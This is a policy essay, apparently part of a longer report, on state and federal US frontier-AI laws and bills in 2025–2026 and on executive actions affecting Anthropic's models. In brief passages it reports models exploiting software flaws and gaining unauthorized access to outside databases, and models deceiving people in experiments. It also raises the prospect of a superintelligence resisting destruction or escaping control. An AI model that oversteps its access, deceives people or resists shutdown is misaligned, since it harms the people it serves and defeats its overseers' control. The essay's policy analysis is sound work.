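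Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further, saying that the act turns debates about AI safety into a "duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This seems to overstate what the act does. The Legislature's findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative section requires due care. A court hearing a negligence case might treat a company's framework as evidence of what a careful developer would do, but the duty would then come from negligence law rather than from the act.

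The best case for disclosure is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad policy if they act too early or may leave people exposed if they wait. On the report's reading, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and helps the government check their claims, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

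Like incident reporting, this works best if small accidents come before a disaster. It also leaves open what the state would do with bad news. If a company reported in its quarterly summary a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of a model it was using internally, the act would not require anyone to respond. If the state then tolerated the risk, it would do so with better information than before, which would make its inaction harder to excuse.

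### The first eleven months

Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but the incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals each year starting in January 2027. Until then, people outside government can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether every large developer has sent its summaries.

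As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under the act. Companies may have complied, or the state may have had too little information to detect violations.

In November 2026, according to Ziosi and colleagues, California was still making basic choices about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. Yet they write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Both the state and the companies it is supposed to check need this kind of expertise, and some of those who worked on the report have since moved to jobs on both sides of the law: one writer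 to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's August report

One dispute over accuracy shows what disclosure can and can't achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on dangers including AI speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

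*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the speed-up at less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. It suspected this estimate was too high, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it hid how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

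The August report was probably not an SB 53 filing. The act requires a framework, a report with each release and confidential summaries of internal risk, but not a long public report every few months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favorable commentary, that Anthropic revealed a lot that "it did not have to disclose". The company may have sent the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the same assessments, but that would be confidential.

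SB 53 could still apply to the August report, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a frontier developer makes them. It also bans a large developer from misleading people about its compliance with its framework, which might matter if the company's framework included the early warning threshold. Both bans would be hard to enforce here, because METR agreed with the company about the overall risk and said only that crossing the threshold was plausible, and the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

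METR could make its criticism only because Anthropic gave it access, on terms the company had agreed to. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing research methods could itself make AI more dangerous. But it leaves readers having to trust METR for the conclusion, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

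An earlier review had stricter formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their work, though it redacted nothing. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also objected that the argument in Anthropic's previous report, from February, overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

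Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting this criticism, and a law that penalized every awkward sentence might discourage other companies from doing the same. But the public might never have learned about the dispute from the disclosures SB 53 requires. Months after the law took effect, Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, none of which SB 53 requires it to disclose.

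### New York drops its release ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version resembled SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

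Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recounts these changes and calls the result a "remarkably rapid" case of other states following California.

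The final RAISE Act is close to SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, large developers must publish an annual framework covering their risk thresholds, safeguards and internal use of models, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before a release. New York's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, according to the trade publication The Paypers ("New York RAISE Act," November 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York has opened registration for large developers, who do not need the state's approval to keep operating.

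The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomes the match with California because it spares companies a patchwork of conflicting rules. This is a real benefit, but it meant dropping the only provision that would have made some releases unlawful. Legislatures in both states voted for a ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk, California's in 2024 and New York's in 2025, and each governor stopped it from becoming law. The governors were elected too, so this was not undemocratic, but the legislatures' votes make it hard to argue that voters' representatives never wanted a limit.

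### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 passed with broad support (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) that the audits start in 2028 and that no other state had required them.

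An outside audit addresses an obvious weakness of SB 53, under which the company mostly reports on itself, but auditors are hard to find. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell 2026) argues that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist. California has begun to work on this problem. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* covers new laws that the governor's office describes as the first American standards for independent AI audits.

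An AI auditor who checks a developer against its own framework may find that it complies perfectly with weak commitments. Supporters often compare AI auditors to accountants, as in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but an accountant checks a company's books against standards that the company did not write. Because the AI audits are annual, a dangerous model could also be in use for months before the auditor looked at how the company had tested it.

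Disclosure laws like these may spread, though Congress could still preempt them all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three states could set a de facto national standard, because their economies are large and developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

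### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

All of SB 53's public disclosure duties depend on a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators chose a compute threshold because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't escape the law by splitting its training into stages.

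Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold might catch routine projects and miss smaller models trained by more efficient methods (Carnegie Endowment 2025). In December 2026 Anthropic provided the best evidence so far that the second part of this warning was correct. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), so it roughly matches California's way of counting.

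A Claude model trained with less compute than SB 53's threshold is not a frontier model under the law, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, assess its catastrophic risks or report critical safety incidents involving it. Anthropic has published detailed reports anyway, but a competitor could lawfully publish none for a model below the threshold.

A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations to train. A single model above that threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, which means it must publish a framework, though only for the models that qualify. But the whistleblower rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

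The greater danger is that a company could build frontier models without ever crossing SB 53's compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, 机器之心 reports, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Such a company would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

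An invented rate shows how fast this can happen. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and a dangerous model needs 4 × 10^26 operations today:

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Covered at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| One year later | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Two years later | 4.4 × 10^25 | No |

The model would be as dangerous as before, but after two years anyone could build it without having to report to the state. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25. At this hypothetical rate, the tenfold cut would keep the model covered for about two more years, but it would also cover many additional, less capable models.

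Another option is to measure ability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit based on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Testing the finished model would be more informative, but a developer would not have the scores until after training, when the model might already be dangerous.

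SB 53 makes this choice harder. The Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, considering whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation meets the first criterion much better than capability tests do, but McCandlish's statement suggests that outsiders may struggle to verify it. They had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models took, so even close observers may have been wrong about which of those models the law covered.

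## Federal bills for approval before release, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and late 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would require federal review of finished AI models before their public release. The first, from Senator Mitt Romney, would have let an official forbid a release. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal followed their 2023 framework with a bill in September 2025 that would require government testing but sets no standard for passing. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI and to require developers of other advanced systems to get federal permission. Congress has passed none of these bills, and only the Sanders–Casar bill clearly requires a company to wait for approval.

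### What follows a failed review under Romney's bill

Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent as cosponsors. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, an under secretary with national security experience to run it.

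The bill covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, accessible to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or hacking. The office could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This keeps its job manageable, but if a model tended to resist its developer's control, the office could act only by treating that as one of the listed risks, such as a cyber risk.

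Section 5 lays out the review:

1. Within a year of enactment, the under secretary designs an evaluation and a standard rubric for judging the results. The under secretary also sets a "baseline risk", which measures what a person could do to create such a threat without the model.
2. A developer that wants to release a model runs the evaluation itself and sends the results to the office with a written notice.
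3. The under secretary may open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. Reviewers can demand more material. They decide whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks.
4. The under secretary tells the developer the result within five days.

The under secretary "may prohibit deployment" after finding that the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, but is not required to. The under secretary can prohibit it only if they tell the developer within the five days.

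If the under secretary prohibits the release, the developer is entitled to an explanation. It can then submit new material for a second review, which gets priority and has another 90-day limit. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A company that lost both reviews and the appeal would have waited about nine months, and its model might no longer be at the frontier by then.

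Under Section 9, anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison. Any other violation of the act carries a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general can go to court. A developer could avoid the prison term by never sending its notice, because the office can prohibit a model only after a review, and a first review starts only when the notice is sent. The developer would risk fines of up to $365 million a year, which is less than 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. A court order would probably end the violation before long, but even a few days' delay would be too long for a model that anyone could download.

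The bill also doesn't make clear whether a company has to wait for the office's decision. It requires developers to evaluate the model and give notice, and it forbids them to release a prohibited model, but it doesn't expressly forbid a release during the 90 days. The Commerce Department could add a waiting period by regulation, and presumably would. Without one, a company could release the model the same day it gave notice. Even with one, the company could release the model if the period ended before the office acted, as drug makers could under the 1938 drug law. Romney's proposal is therefore better described as a veto than as a license.

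The bill sets only a vague standard for using the veto. Suppose that one in 1,000 determined amateurs could make a dangerous pathogen without AI, and that a new model raises this to two in 1,000. A good evaluation would reveal the doubling, but the under secretary would still have to decide whether it is acceptable, with only the word "sufficiently" as guidance. Congress would receive the rubric and yearly statistics on review outcomes, so it could at least object. A developer can appeal a prohibition, but the bill gives members of the public no procedure for challenging a decision to allow a model's release.

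### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, the same day that Governor Newsom signed SB 53. S. 2938 would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported, but they would not have to pass the tests.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* requires anyone who builds a system using more than 10^26 operations to take part in a new Department of Energy evaluation program and to give the Secretary of Energy any necessary materials on request. These may include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody may deploy such a system without meeting both requirements. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

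The department would attack each model with teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, estimate how likely it was to cause various incidents, and give the developer a formal report. It would also recommend ways to contain the risks. No provision makes release depend on the report's contents.

If testers get a new model to design a pathogen and guide a novice through making it, the company can still release the model after receiving the report, as long as it has cooperated and given the department everything it asked for. If the company refuses to send one of the requested files, it owes at least $1 million for every day the model is on the market.

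An energy secretary alarmed by the results might still try to prevent deployment. A company that has not answered a request for materials cannot lawfully deploy, so the department could keep requesting more, or insist that the company had not finished participating. The bill never defines participation, which leaves room for this argument. But these tactics would be a poor substitute for a power to refuse, and judges might well decide that the department was claiming a power Congress had chosen not to give it.

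The sponsors wanted to collect evidence for Congress to act on later. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and suggest whether a new agency is necessary. Licensing had been the first heading of the senators' 2023 framework, but under this bill it would be one of several recommendations that Congress could ignore. The program must also develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

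The bill still has merit. It requires an official assessment of whether tested systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and it sends that assessment to elected legislators instead of letting an agency quietly decide what risk is tolerable. But companies could keep releasing models at any level of risk until Congress passed a second law, and the public would not see much of the evidence because the testing would be classified.

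Congress would keep control of the bill's scope as well. The secretary may propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That means a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Elected officials would therefore decide which companies have to submit to testing, which is good for accountability and bad for keeping up with the technology. Take the rate imagined earlier, at which better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Over the seven years of the program, the total cut would be:

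3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,187

By the end of the period, a company could stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations and build a model that would have taken 2 × 10^29 at the start. The department might foresee this, but either chamber of Congress could still prevent it from responding by neglecting the issue.

The bill also defines loss of control too broadly. The definition includes any case of a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which every language model does sometimes. Loss of control is one of the "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the department must estimate. Unless the department sorted incidents by severity, it would report to Congress that the likelihood was close to 100 percent for every model it tested.

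A much broader AI framework from Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also includes an Energy Department program with the same name and a similar purpose, according to a summary from her office.

### A ban, a pause and a charter

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Sanders' office had announced the bill three weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described its aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control.

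The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition. Sanders and Casar's summary from the time of their announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance. If the bill covers only systems that exceed it, a machine exactly as capable as people in every field would fall outside the first part of the definition, though perhaps not the second. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is narrower in another way, because it covers only systems that can work autonomously for long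 periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and might be able to modify themselves in ways that escape human control.

Under this bill, Congress itself would decide whether anyone should build such machines, a question no senator asked in 2023. An agency would have no applications to consider or benefits to weigh, and it could not grant exceptions. The decision would be public in a way that a finding of "sufficiently mitigated" would not be.

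Officials would still have to use judgment to apply the ban. AI models already outdo people at many tasks, so officials would have to decide how to count "most". Nobody can safely test directly whether a system is able to destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence. They might think there was a 1 percent chance that a particular model had this ability, and would then have to decide whether that was enough to ban it.

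The bill tries to deal with this by acting on earlier signs. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban. The difference matters because language models have already deceived people in experiments, so a strict ban on systems with that capacity would probably cover models now on sale.

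Development of advanced AI would also pause immediately. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the other bills. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give a lot of power to whoever controls the staffing. The Senate could prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, without ever voting for a long pause. A president who disliked the law could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules.

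After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department would therefore be involved before a dangerous model existed.

This is full licensing, and the clearest version any member of Congress has proposed. But the sponsors leave the department to write the safety rules, with advice from a board of experts, so how much risk a license would permit is still undecided for every advanced system that is not superintelligent.

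Individuals who violated the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built, although such a system might resist.

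Some people inside the industry support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should be playing such games. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, and its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach".

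### Emergency orders and hired verifiers

The more measured bills mostly let companies release their models and give the government a way to intervene. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow as of September 2026. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited a summer of AI incidents and asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws.

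The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July, and Trahan proposed revisions in November. The July version, summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged from California's SB 53 and adds federal enforcement. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit and publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements. They would also have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had yet been harmed, which would close a gap in SB 53.

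The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The bill does not require a license for the AI model itself. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unlike most proposals, the bill defines this standard. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

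This is the most explicit standard in any of the federal bills, and it permits a great deal of risk. At the value per life used in the SB 1047 example, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would pass if its anticipated benefits exceeded $80 billion. At one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is $8 trillion, and some people in the industry expect AI to produce more than that. The standard sets no upper limit on the risk, so a company that promised large enough benefits could justify almost any chance of catastrophe. It also doesn't require that the people who bear the risk receive the benefits. The definition lends itself to this kind of calculation, though a verifier might decline to do it this way.

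The summary does not list a poor assessment as a reason to stop a release. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, so the government would bear the burden of proof, which falls on the developer under a license. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

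Two details of the coverage look like mistakes. The under secretary in charge could raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, even though better training methods are making lower thresholds necessary. The stricter duties depend on revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent more than $10 billion on AI development would still avoid the verifier if its revenue was below $5 billion. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing while it worked on superintelligence would have only the lightest duties.

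The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors had California's, New York's and Illinois's laws in mind. An earlier draft was called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects to the FRONTIER Act's preemption as well, and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

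On November 19, 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let states adopt stronger rules rather than preempt them. Officials would have "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their models are widely used. That could describe a license, but the sponsors have not yet published the bill's text, and an emergency power usually lets a company proceed until officials stop it.

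Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI safety board.

A draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would go further than an emergency power, because it would let the government block releases. Its effect would depend heavily on whether officials had to act within a deadline and on what grounds they could act. Romney's bill shows how much the word "may" and the lack of a waiting period can matter.

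All the emergency powers work if somebody notices the danger while there is still time to act, as might happen with a model that starts breaking into other companies' systems. They are much less useful against a small chance of a very large disaster, because a model that carries such a risk may not look like an emergency when it is released, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is not "imminent" in any ordinary sense.

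### Innovation, China and official discretion

Opponents of approval before release say it would delay useful technology. Sponsors have mostly responded by limiting their bills. Romney's bill states that new requirements should not keep out new companies, and would confine testing to a few kinds of risk. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and pointed out that his bill focuses on the largest developers. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

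The delay is a real cost, and it is possible to say roughly how much safety would be worth it. Suppose a 90-day review holds back a model that would bring $1 billion of benefits a month. The delay costs $3 billion. If the deaths of 8 billion people count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by:

$3,000,000,000 / $80,000,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000000375

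That is about one in 27 million. The result is subject to all the doubts about putting a monetary value on extinction, but it suggests that a three-month delay is worthwhile if reviewers can find dangerous models at all. If their tests don't work, the public gets nothing from the delay. Critics therefore have a stronger case against the tests than against the wait.

A harder objection is that an American review or pause would only give China time to catch up. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

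The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders also urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits. But the bill's domestic pause would start at once and would not depend on China's agreement. Romney's bill takes a more traditional approach, requiring sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check who their foreign customers are and report suspicious ones.

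A pause in one country could make things worse if the main danger is that a hostile government will have the most powerful AI. But if the danger is that nobody will be able to control such a system, it hardly matters who builds it first, and an American company that wins the race may only bring the disaster sooner. Sanders plainly has loss of control in mind. He said that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Trump's remark makes sense only if the winner can control the AI it builds.

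On paper, the review requirements also apply to Chinese models. Romney's bill covers any model that exceeds the threshold and is available to Americans, whoever made it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a Chinese developer to give the Department of Energy its model weights on request before selling in the United States, which few would do. Officials could bar a developer that refused from the American market, but they could do little about a model that Americans had already downloaded.

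The last objection is that an official with discretion to refuse a release can do so for bad reasons, such as to punish a company that has annoyed the president, or approve one for equally bad reasons. Romney's bill is open to this abuse because the under secretary works with undefined terms and the Secretary of Commerce can overturn a prohibition simply by finding it "appropriate" to do so. Hawley had told the 2023 hearings that industries capture their regulators, and his bill with Blumenthal avoids the problem by giving the department no power to refuse a release.

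Trahan's answer was to rely less on the agency. In a Q&A on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technologies as the laboratories. State attorneys general would share enforcement, so federal inaction alone could not leave the law unenforced. The argument about attorneys general is good, but relying on private verifiers replaces the risk that an industry captures an agency with the more ordinary risk that a company pays its own examiner. The sponsors evidently saw this, because the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

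Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| Bill | May a company release its model if officials never answer? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Romney, S. 5616 | Probably, after sending its evaluation and notice and waiting out any period set by regulation | Expired in January 2025 |
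| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Yes, if it has taken part in the program and supplied what officials asked for | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar | No | Introduced in September 2026, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Yes | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted, revisions proposed in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Apparently yes | Outline only |
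| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar | Depends on the final text | Draft |

Romney introduced his bill too late for it to pass, two weeks before the 118th Congress and his own time in the Senate ended, and it expired with that Congress. Any bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 that Congress has not passed will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. To revive them, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.

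Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A week later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One measure in that article, which would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits for advanced AI, appears to be the FRONTIER Act.

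Of the remaining bills, the Sanders–Casar bill has the worst prospects in the new Congress. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to pass in September, when legislators were struggling to agree even on much milder rules. It may still have influence, since AI is likely to be a prominent issue in the 2028 presidential campaign and the bill gives progressives a starting position. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill should be easier to pass because it has a sponsor from each party and would require companies only to cooperate. By December, however, it had been before the Commerce Committee for more than a year.

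The House bills that rely on disclosure, audits and emergency orders look more likely to pass, though their sponsors will have to settle the dispute over state laws. Beyer said in November that he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act and working with the relevant committees, which suggests a bill in 2027. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft may be the best chance to create a power to block releases, because Thune was majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle such a bill.

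Any of these bills would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the White House accord of September 2026 lets him deal with the companies without a statute.

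## Government permission without a statute in 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration took one frontier model off the market and held back another. It had no AI licensing law, so it used an executive order that disclaims any licensing power, a 2018 export control statute, and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

### The order of June 2

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump postponed the planned May 21 signing of a broader order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that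 allows voluntary federal vetting*. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

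The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could therefore ignore the arrangement and release its model, so on paper this was not a license. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them.

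The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold, so the order would leave out many of the catastrophic risks that the bills before Congress cover, even if every company took part.

### Fable 5 is withdrawn after three days

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable beforehand and approved its release.

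At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

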